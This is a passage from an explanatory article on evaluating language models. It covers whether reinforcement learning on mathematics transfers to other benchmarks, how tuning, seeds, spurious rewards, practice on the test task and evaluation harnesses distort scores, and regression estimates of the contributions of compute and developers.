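Here π stands for the model's probabilities. RL on mathematics makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely. This preference spreads to other problems to the extent that the model represents them in a similar way. In the limiting case that the team analysed, the probability of picking a strategy that works on a new problem x′ becomes

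π_RL(M | x′) = π₀(S ∩ M | x′) / π₀(S | x′)

M is the set of strategies that work on the new problem, S is the set that training favours for that problem, and π₀ stands for the probabilities before training.

Suppose a model facing a new problem picks algebra 30% of the time, trial and error 10% and recalling a fact 60%, and training leaves only the first two. If only algebra works, the chance of picking a working strategy rises from 30% to 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. If only recalling a fact works, it falls from 60% to zero. The same training can therefore help on one task and hurt on another. SFT favours only the strategies that the other model demonstrated, so it should discard more of the useful ones. This could also explain why copying solutions written by a larger Qwen model hurt Gemma more than Qwen.

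Cheng, Huang and colleagues looked for such a shift in 240 questions from six benchmarks. They collected 16 solutions to each question from Qwen before and after training, and used a language model to group the solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, Qwen used three methods before training, but all 16 of its solutions after training used the same one.

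This is good evidence that RL narrows the choice of strategies. But Qwen's scores had risen on all six of those benchmarks, so the analysis doesn't show that a lost strategy caused any of the declines. The team gives single examples for the declines, and one of them could be explained equally well by the model choosing the right action but failing to stop. When asked to look up facts about axolotls, the untrained model wrote one correct request to a search tool. The trained model wrote the same request but then invented further exchanges with the tool, and the scorer marked it wrong.

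Comparing this study with Huan's is a better test, because both teams trained the same base model with RL on nearly the same problems.

| Benchmark | Huan and colleagues, before and after RL | Cheng, Huang and colleagues, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
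| HaluEval | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

The two trained models scored almost the same on ACPBench, but the untrained model, which was the same in both studies, scored 10.7% in Huan's study and 54.3% in the other. The teams must have presented or scored the questions differently. Most of the 55-point gain in Huan's study may therefore have come from the model learning to answer in the format the test software expected, rather than from transfer from mathematics to planning.

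On IFEval and HaluEval, scores changed in opposite directions in the two studies. Cheng, Huang and colleagues write that transfer depends on the training data, the benchmark and the base model, but all three were almost the same in both studies. The later team trained for 200 steps and the earlier one for 140, and their test settings may also have differed. Such details can apparently turn a small gain into a loss.

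The theory shows that RL can cause both gains and losses, so the two experiments don't contradict each other in principle, but it doesn't explain why their results differ. It also doesn't predict which benchmarks will improve, because that depends on how similarly a model represents two problems, and the team reports no measurement of this for Qwen or Gemma. A convincing test would measure that similarity and use it to predict the gains and losses before training.

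### New skills or old ones used more often

If RL only brings out what a model can already do, the untrained model should solve the same problems when it has enough attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave each model 1,024 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, training doubled Qwen's success rate on a single attempt, from 16% to 33%. But over all the attempts, the untrained model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 25. A difference of two problems could easily be chance, but there is no sign that training increased the number of problems the model could solve.

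The result was the opposite on BoxNet, a puzzle the untrained model rarely solved. Training raised the share of problems solved at least once from 34% to 51%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found a similar expansion on zebra puzzles. Both results fit the idea that RL can add skills where pretraining supplied little.

Repeated failures don't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a rare ability looks much like a missing one. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.29% (one-sided 95% bound). Many attempts can also make a weak model look capable. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, the untrained Qwen got every question right at least once, but random guessing would almost certainly do the same with as many attempts.

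### Unknown pretraining and human categories

All three studies leave a domain out of only the last stage of training. The pretraining data for Qwen and Gemma already included programs, science and logic puzzles, and outsiders do not know how many or how closely these resembled the test items. When mathematics training raises a programming score, it may have taught the model something that programming requires, or it may have made the model use programming ability it already had. Researchers could rule out the second explanation by pretraining a model on text they had chosen, but the cost would probably limit them to small models.

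The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, fewer than the leading models, and size can change the result. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues gave their models many attempts at AIME problems, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, but the untrained 32-billion-parameter model never did. Large developers also rarely train on one domain alone. In the same study, copies trained on all six domains together roughly matched or beat single-domain copies on each domain, though they had six times as many problems in total.

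"Mathematics" and "code" are also human categories, and a model may not handle everything in a category the same way. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of the smaller Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another on mostly hard ones. The copy trained on harder problems scored higher on AIME 2024 (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, a test of short programs (73.1% against 82.3%). The two scored almost the same on LiveCodeBench, which has harder programming problems. Whether mathematics training helps with code therefore depends on which mathematics problems are used for training and which programming problems are used for testing.

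## Experiments that keep the task and change how the system is built or tested

Two teams trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning on nearly the same mathematics problems. The model's score for following instructions rose slightly in one study and fell in the other, so something besides the training method must have affected the result. To find out what a score depends on, researchers keep the benchmark fixed and change one part of the system or the test at a time, such as the training method, the hyperparameters, the program's random choices or the harness.

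Whether a gain on one task predicts gains on others depends partly on what caused it. If an arithmetic score rose because developers spent months adjusting settings for arithmetic, or used training data that resembled the test, the rise gives no reason to expect their new training procedure to improve chemistry scores.

### Old and new methods, light and heavy tuning

Suppose a team invents a training method and spends two months tuning its hyperparameters. It then compares the new method with an older one run with default settings. The table gives hypothetical scores on 200 arithmetic problems.

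| | Light tuning | Heavy tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 70% | 83% |
| New method | 72% | 85% |

The team publishes only the 70% and 85% scores and credits the new method with the 15-point difference. With equal tuning, the new method adds two points, which could easily be chance on 200 problems, and the other 13 come from tuning. A chemistry laboratory that adopted the method without the tuning should expect to gain two points at most, and only if the gain carries over, so it might do better to tune its old method.

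The effects of method and tuning don't always simply add together. A new method may do worse than the old one at default settings but better once both are tuned, in which case the improvement comes from combining the new method with tuning. A team can detect this only by testing both methods with and without tuning. Inventors have little incentive to run all four tests, because tuning the old method costs money and usually makes the new one look less impressive.

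### Earlier re-runs

Other researchers have often tested the missing versions later. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis et al., 2017) used an automatic search to tune several language model designs. The LSTM, a design from the 1990s, beat newer designs that had better published scores. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported record results with a plain LSTM and a different training procedure, so the finding probably does not depend on one team's tuning software.

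Researchers in other fields found similar problems:

- Lucic and colleagues (2018), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. With enough tuning and restarts, most methods reached similar scores.
- Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the same program ten times with the same settings and changed only the *random seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the averages differed as if they came from two different methods.
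- Musgrave and colleagues (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, re-ran methods that teach a network to judge how similar two images are. Under equal conditions, years of reported progress shrank to very little.
- Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tried many published changes to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a single body of code and on several tasks. Most changes made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly small, or came from developers who had used the same code.

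The last result is the most directly relevant to extrapolation, because a change that helps only in its inventors' code will not help a laboratory that writes its own. But a re-run can also fail because the people repeating the experiment know less about a new method than its inventors and tune it badly. A failed re-run is therefore better evidence against the method when they have searched every method's settings equally thoroughly.

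### Re-testing models trained for mathematics

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, applied the same approach to language models that solve mathematics problems. They first measured how much a score changes when the model stays the same. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the random seed affects its answers even after training. Much of the research relies on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

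| What the team changed | Largest reported effect on a score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points |
| Temperature (how random the choice of tokens is) | 15 points |
| Top-p (how many of the less likely tokens the model may choose) | 8 points |
| The computers that ran the test | 8 points |
| The test software | 4.5 points for one model, none for another |

The computers used to run a model can affect its results because different chips and software can round numbers slightly differently, and one changed token early in a long solution can alter everything after it.

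The team then re-tested published models on the same software and hardware, using ten seeds for the small tests and the best settings for each model. Several developers had used reinforcement learning to further train DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on solutions from a larger one. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation between individual runs after the ±.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
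|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the models trained this way, they considered only DeepScaleR clearly better than its starting model across the benchmarks.

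They also count STILL-3 among the failures, although it scored six points higher than the starting model on AIME 2024. The seed alone would rarely produce a gap that large, because an average over ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run (√10 ≈ 3.2). But all ten runs use the same 30 problems. For a score of 29% on 30 problems, the formula used for the arithmetic test gives a standard error of about eight points, and repeating the same problems removes only part of that error. On AIME 2025, a newer exam of the same kind, STILL-3 led by 1.7 points. It may be better at the 2024 problems without being better at competition mathematics in general.

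The results for the two years differed more for models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. For one of them, LIMR, training raised the AIME 2024 score from 20.7% to 30.7%, but the AIME 2025 score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting, in which a system adapts to particular problems or a particular test. However, the 2025 exam was harder, and scores below 10% correspond to fewer than three problems, so a small real gain would be hard to detect.

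Hochlehnert's team concludes that SFT generalises better than RL. For example, OpenThinker, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, against 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from. In Huan's experiment, SFT on mathematics damaged other abilities, but the two results may not conflict, because Hochlehnert's team tested only mathematics. Hochlehnert's comparison also does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the SFT and RL models came from different developers, with different data and often different starting models.

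### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the problems and training settings the same but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with worse rewards. They then tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had scored 49.4% before training.

| What the program rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
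|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all attempts, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. If the team had tried only the reward for correct answers, it would have seemed natural to credit the whole gain to learning from them. The result did not carry over to most other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also gained from rewards for wrong answers, but Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models usually gained nothing from meaningless rewards, and some got worse.

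Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to a behavior the model already had. In 65% of its solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then predicted the code's output, although it could not run the code. These solutions were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for solutions in words alone. After training with random rewards, nearly 96% of its solutions contained code.

To test whether code mattered, the team made models begin each answer by saying they would solve the problem in Python, without further training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another experiment, the team rewarded responses for putting the answer in the required box only if they contained no Python, and the gain from this format reward disappeared. Code cannot be the whole explanation, because rewarding wrong answers still raised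 the MATH-500 score when responses containing Python earned no reward.

Random rewards can favour a habit even though good and bad solutions receive them equally often. Shao and colleagues traced this to a safeguard called *clipping*, which limits how far one round of training can change the probability of a token. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit of 108%, so every push upwards counts, but pushes downwards stop counting once its probability falls below 72%. A token with a probability of 1% can reach both limits, at 1.2% and 0.8%. On balance, random pushes therefore strengthen what the model was already likely to write. When the team removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, and some runs improved while others got worse by chance.

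The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same untrained model on the same benchmark, 15 points more than Shao's team. From that starting score, the gain from training with random rewards would have been about six points instead of 21. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Part of the apparent learning may therefore have only made up for a prompt that suited the model badly.

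Other researchers suspect that the model saw the test problems during pretraining and that almost any reward can make it recite the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames this contamination for unreliable results in the field, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the parts of the network that switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. The second study treats a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before reward training and right afterwards. This criterion is weak because a model that switched from reasoning in words to writing code would show the same change.

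Shao's own results give some support to contamination as an explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, the inferior rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B still solved familiar problems when the team changed the numbers, which a stored answer would not explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its own training problems do not appear in the listed sources of Qwen's data. That makes leaked training problems less likely, but it does not show that the benchmark problems were new to the model.

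The two explanations can both be true, and they lead to similar expectations for other models. A model without the useful habit, or without the memorised answers, should gain little from random rewards. In their revised 2026 abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. They also re-ran two published methods that need few or no correct answers. Both worked well on Qwen models and usually failed on the others, so their earlier success had depended partly on the choice of model.

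### Giving every model the same preparation

Developers can also raise a score by training a model on the kind of task in a benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination, in which the training data contains items from the test. A developer may include many multiple-choice questions in the training data, or choose data that raises benchmark scores, without using any test items. Like a student practising on old exams, the developer has broken no rule.

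Such practice makes it hard to compare models. The team tested 56 base models on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, and on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. They split the models at November 2023, around the time that developers began to mention practices of this kind in their reports, and fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

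Here A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, r is the accuracy of guessing, and ε is random noise. The number c is the point where more compute starts to raise accuracy above guessing, and α is how fast accuracy then rises. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

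The team then trained every model on the same practice material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the remaining difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant.

This suggests that much of the newer models' advantage came from practice. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave practice to some of the older models but not others. Doing so recreated a gap of roughly the same size, which closed when they gave both groups further practice.

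They also changed only the format of the questions. In the usual form of MMLU, a model is given four lettered options and chooses one. In a *cloze* test, the model is given only the question, and the evaluator takes the answer the model assigns the highest probability as its choice.

| Benchmark | Cloze format | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | No significant advantage for newer models | Large advantage |
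| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | No significant advantage | Large advantage |
| ARC Challenge (school questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles) | No significant advantage | Large advantage |

Leaked answers would probably have helped newer models in both formats, so the results fit better with newer models having become good at choosing between lettered options. Treating MMLU scores as a measure of knowledge would have overstated the newer models' gains over older ones.

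Equal preparation also changed the models' ranking. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum 16. Among the Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families, for example, Qwen 1.5 had seemed the best, and all the Pythia models had done no better than guessing. After the same preparation, all three families improved with compute in much the same way.

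The practice removed the advantage of being newer, but it did not hide all differences between models. Models with more compute still did better afterwards, and the relationship between compute and performance became more regular. Among the older models, a straight-line fit to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before practice and 95% after 64,000 practice examples.

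Which score a user should prefer depends on whether they will train the model themselves. A company that will train a model on its own invoices should care about the score after preparation, because the other developer's head start may disappear. A company that will use the model as it is benefits from the developer's practice if its work resembles that practice. The procedure also requires suitable training data and access to each model, and outsiders often lack that access for the leading commercial systems.

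Researchers now call this procedure *train-before-test*. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that a later study found that related benchmarks often rank models very differently, but agree much more closely once every model has had the same preparation. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from uneven practice rather than from differences in what the models can learn to do. This makes it safer to expect that a model that beats another on one benchmark will also beat it on a related one, but only if both get similar training for the new task.

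*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* also proposes a way to prepare models without a large collection of solved problems. Each model first trains on one example from the benchmark, then on the remaining questions without their answers. In the version of this second step that Shao's team studied, the program treats the model's own most common answer as correct. After this preparation, the models' rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, agreed much more closely.

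This less resource-intensive procedure may not make the comparison fair. When Shao's team re-ran training on one example and training on the model's most common answers, both methods usually helped Qwen models and not others. Equal preparation is fair only if it familiarises each model with the task to a similar degree. If it mainly brings out habits that one family already had, it could give that family a new advantage.

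### One model, two harnesses

The test setup can change a model's score without any retraining. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize reported that the model scored 62.7% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

A score on these games reflects efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is calculated by dividing the number of actions people need by the number the model needs, then squaring the result, up to a maximum of 100%. A model that takes 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25%, so Astra's score of 62.7% does not mean that it solved 62.7% of the games.

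ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, the adapter replaces earlier parts with a summary, a process called *compaction*. ARC Prize repeated the test at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

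| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort seems to matter a great deal with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, though the Provider Adapter's scores are so close to 100% that there is little room for a difference. An experiment with only one harness could therefore mislead readers about how much reasoning effort matters.

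Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded its models' private reasoning after every action. So GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

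OpenAI argues that a test should use a model the way its developers trained it and its customers use it. Both settings are part of ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming tool. On this view, 99.9% is closer to what Astra can do, and the Standard harness measures how well Astra performs under an unusual handicap.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the opposite view, because the system that scored 99.9% was a model plus software that managed its memory, while OpenAI sells the model. ARC Prize also keeps the Standard harness as its basis for comparing companies, and thinks a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. But it now publishes both results, treating the second as a separate measure of how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it.

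In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that people built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts as fair any general settings that all customers can use, if testers report them and the cost. An earlier test shows why this distinction matters for extrapolation. With a hand-designed harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reports. The designers had supplied much of the skill through the harness, and it did not carry over to the second game. Memory settings that contain nothing about the games are more likely to help on other long tasks, but these two scores don't show by how much.

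The 62.7% and 99.9% scores both depend on the harness as well as the model. Even the Standard harness favours models that write good notes. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with another company's model under the same conditions. The 99.9% score is more relevant to someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's memory settings.

Early news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two results came from different models and different harnesses. This repeats the mistake of comparing a lightly tuned old method with a heavily tuned new one.

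| | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the public games only |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

As The Next Web points out, the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. The scores in the right-hand column are less comparable because Astra's comes from a different set of games. The public games were probably easier for Sol, which scored 13.3% on them with the official harness, so its 38.3% may overstate how well it would have done on the games Astra played.

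## Statistical estimates of what compute, shared methods and developers contribute

Retraining a leading model with one factor changed, to see what that factor contributed, costs too much. No company is likely to rebuild GPT-6 Astra with a tenth of the compute, for example. Researchers instead compare models that developers have already released, using *regression*, a statistical method that estimates how a result changes with one factor while the others stay the same.

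If one model scores 85% on an arithmetic test and another scores 90%, researchers can't tell from those two scores whether compute or the developers' skill made the difference. With data on hundreds of models, they can compare large and small models from the same company, and models from different companies that used similar amounts of compute.

### From 809 models to one equation

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses regression to analyze the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Most of the scores came from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

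Each model's training compute was estimated as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. For example, Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

They also corrected the scores for guessing. If guessing gets 10% of the questions right, a raw score of 55% becomes 50%, because the model has covered half the distance from 10% to 100%. They then converted the corrected scores to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the share of successes divided by the share of failures. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 60% has 0.41, and 90% has 2.20. Finally, they fitted the equation

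Yᵢ = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(cᵢ) + δ_t + ν_j + εᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the log-odds of model i's score, cᵢ is its training compute, and β₀ is a constant. The other terms have the following meanings:

- β_c is the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute.
- δ_t is the average advantage of models released in period t over those from the first period, at equal compute. It covers methods that spread through the whole field.
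- ν_j is developer j's average advantage over small developers.
- εᵢ is whatever remains for the individual model, such as the effects of fine-tuning, specialisation and luck.

### What an advantage is worth in compute

The estimate of β_c, 0.79, can be used to convert any other advantage into the increase in compute that would have the same effect. An advantage of *a* in log-odds is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(*a*/β_c). Models from the last period had an advantage of 0.69 over those from the first, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

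Using about 3.3 times the compute would raise the log-odds by 0.41, enough to move a score from 50% to 60%. The table applies the same calculation to other advantages. Mertens and colleagues did not publish the scores in the last column, which are calculated from their coefficient.

| Advantage | Gain in log-odds | Score of a model that would otherwise get 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times the compute | 0.41 | 60% |
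| Shared progress between the first and last periods (worth 7.5 times the compute) | 0.69 | 67% |
| 10 times the compute | 0.79 | 69% |
| A very efficient model instead of a very inefficient one (worth 41 times the compute) | 1.27 | 78% |
| 5,000 times the compute | 2.92 | 95% |

The 41-fold gap is between the models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency among those from the ten major developers, after the regression removes the effects of compute, period and developer. Two models from the same company can therefore use the same compute in the same period and still get very different scores. The gap pools all ten developers, so some of them may have a smaller spread.

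The estimated effect of compute also depends on which models the researchers include. Among the larger models from major developers, β_c was only 0.47. At that rate, going from 50% to 60% takes about 7.4 times as much compute, rather than 3.3 times.

### Why compute can explain both 32% and almost 90%

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance. Developers and shared progress together explained about 21%, and the remaining 47% was specific to individual models. But for the best models of each period, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute.

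The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 32% describes differences among hundreds of models, many of which used similar amounts of compute. On the leaderboard, 211 base models account for 770 entries. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model have almost the same compute, so compute can't explain why one does better than another.

The frontier result comes from comparing the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 log-odds, while estimated compute rose almost 5,000-fold. A compute increase that large corresponds to a gain of 2.9 log-odds, far more than the difference between an efficient and an inefficient model. Similarly, age explains most of the height difference between a toddler and an adult, but only part of the variation in height within a primary school.

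The two percentages also measure different things. The 32% is a share of variance. For the frontier, Mertens and colleagues added up the estimated contributions to each model's log-odds and calculated compute's share of the total, which was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. That share depends on the baseline from which compute's contribution is measured. The published figures are consistent with a baseline of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a baseline of 10²⁰ would lower Llama 2's share to about 69%.

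Apart from compute, GPT-4.5 gained 0.7 log-odds over Llama 2 from shared progress and 0.3 from its developer, but lost 1.3 because it was inefficient for an OpenAI model. If these estimates are right, a laboratory that copied GPT-4.5's recipe with only Llama 2's compute should expect to do no better than Llama 2.

GPT-4.5's compute figure may be wrong, because it is an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute would account for 2.1 log-odds instead of 2.9, and the model would look more efficient. With the coefficient for larger models, even the full 5,000-fold increase in compute would account for only 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds gained.

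Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect.ai. DeepSeek V3 then became the best model of the last period, and compute was still the largest contributor. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that compute contributed most to progress at the frontier, but not that compute alone could account for that progress.

Methods mattered more for small models. In the first period, the smallest model from a major developer to reach a score of 15% used 10^23.1 FLOP. In the last period, the smallest such model used 10^21.4 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much. Shared progress and the developers' own advantages contributed about equally to this reduction.

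### The team as a confounder

Companies with the most compute often also have more experienced engineers, better data and more opportunities to tune their models. In a regression without a developer term, the estimated effect of compute would include some of the effect of these advantages. With the term, the estimate of β_c comes from comparing models from the same developer or group of developers, such as Meta's large models with its small ones.

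Developer effects explained between 14% and 34% of the variation, depending on which models Mertens and colleagues included. They estimated that small developers would need 2.3 times as much compute as DeepSeek to get the same results, and about 60 times as much as Microsoft. The estimates are very uncertain for some leading companies. OpenAI's published coefficient implies about a tenfold advantage, but its standard error gives a rough 95% interval from 0.2-fold to more than 500-fold.

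The developer term is a *fixed effect*, an average advantage that the equation assumes stays constant throughout the study. If a company improves faster than the rest of the field, its improvement ends up in the terms for its individual models. A fixed effect also doesn't show what causes the advantage. Microsoft's could come from its engineers, its training data, its fine-tuning or its choice of which models to build.

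Data quality is an important part of this uncertainty, because the equation includes the number of training tokens but not their quality. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured its effect directly by training small models with text collections, model designs and training settings from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better text reduced the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, while better designs and settings reduced it 3.7-fold. They used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model and think that careful selection of text may matter less for large models. But at least for small models, much of the apparent advantage of a developer's methods could come from better text.

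A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. This is known as *distillation*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Estimates of a model's training compute usually leave out the compute used to train its teacher. A developer that distils its small models may therefore look far more efficient than one that trains them from scratch, and a developer without a strong teacher could not get the same result.

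### An efficient recipe for one benchmark

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. The gap between efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, and shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute instead of 7.5-fold. They suggest that the gap grew because some developers had worked specifically on mathematics. This is plausible, because a developer can add mathematics problems to the training data without making the model better at law or history. Noisier scores could also widen the gap.

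An experiment by Patel and Han gives more direct evidence that a recipe can suit some tests better than others. Models trained on the Pile, a text collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The test combined ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so Patel and Han suspect that much of the Pile's specialised material did not help. They expect different text to work better for tests of programming or problem solving.

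*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, makes a similar point about newer and older models. Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, and Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge thinks Llama 2 could probably answer more questions than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, though he did not test this. Few people need those answers, but Qwen3's efficiency on mathematics benchmarks would not predict its performance on those questions.

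A factor such as Microsoft's 60-fold advantage therefore describes performance on MMLU-Pro. A company choosing a model to check its invoices can't assume Microsoft's models would have the same advantage on that task.

### How quickly methods improve

Several teams have estimated how much methods improve each year across the whole field, measured by the fall in the training compute needed for the same performance. If the yearly gain is threefold, developers can match this year's result next year with a third of the compute.

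*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It treated better methods as multiplying each model's effective parameters and data, with both multipliers growing at a constant rate. It estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

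Epoch AI published a newer estimate with researchers from Google DeepMind in December 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on a common scale based on many benchmarks and used the equation

C = k log₁₀(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain from ten times the compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the models within each family shared the same methods and data. Ten times the compute raised capability by an average of 0.39 units. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.30 units a year, so the yearly gain was 10^(0.30/0.39), or about sixfold.

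*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model reached.

The lowest of the four estimates comes from experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with older and newer methods and extrapolated the differences to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The long-run trend among notable models gives this amount of compute for 2023.

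| Study | Yearly gain | Period | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 2012–2023 | Small experiments, extrapolated to large models |
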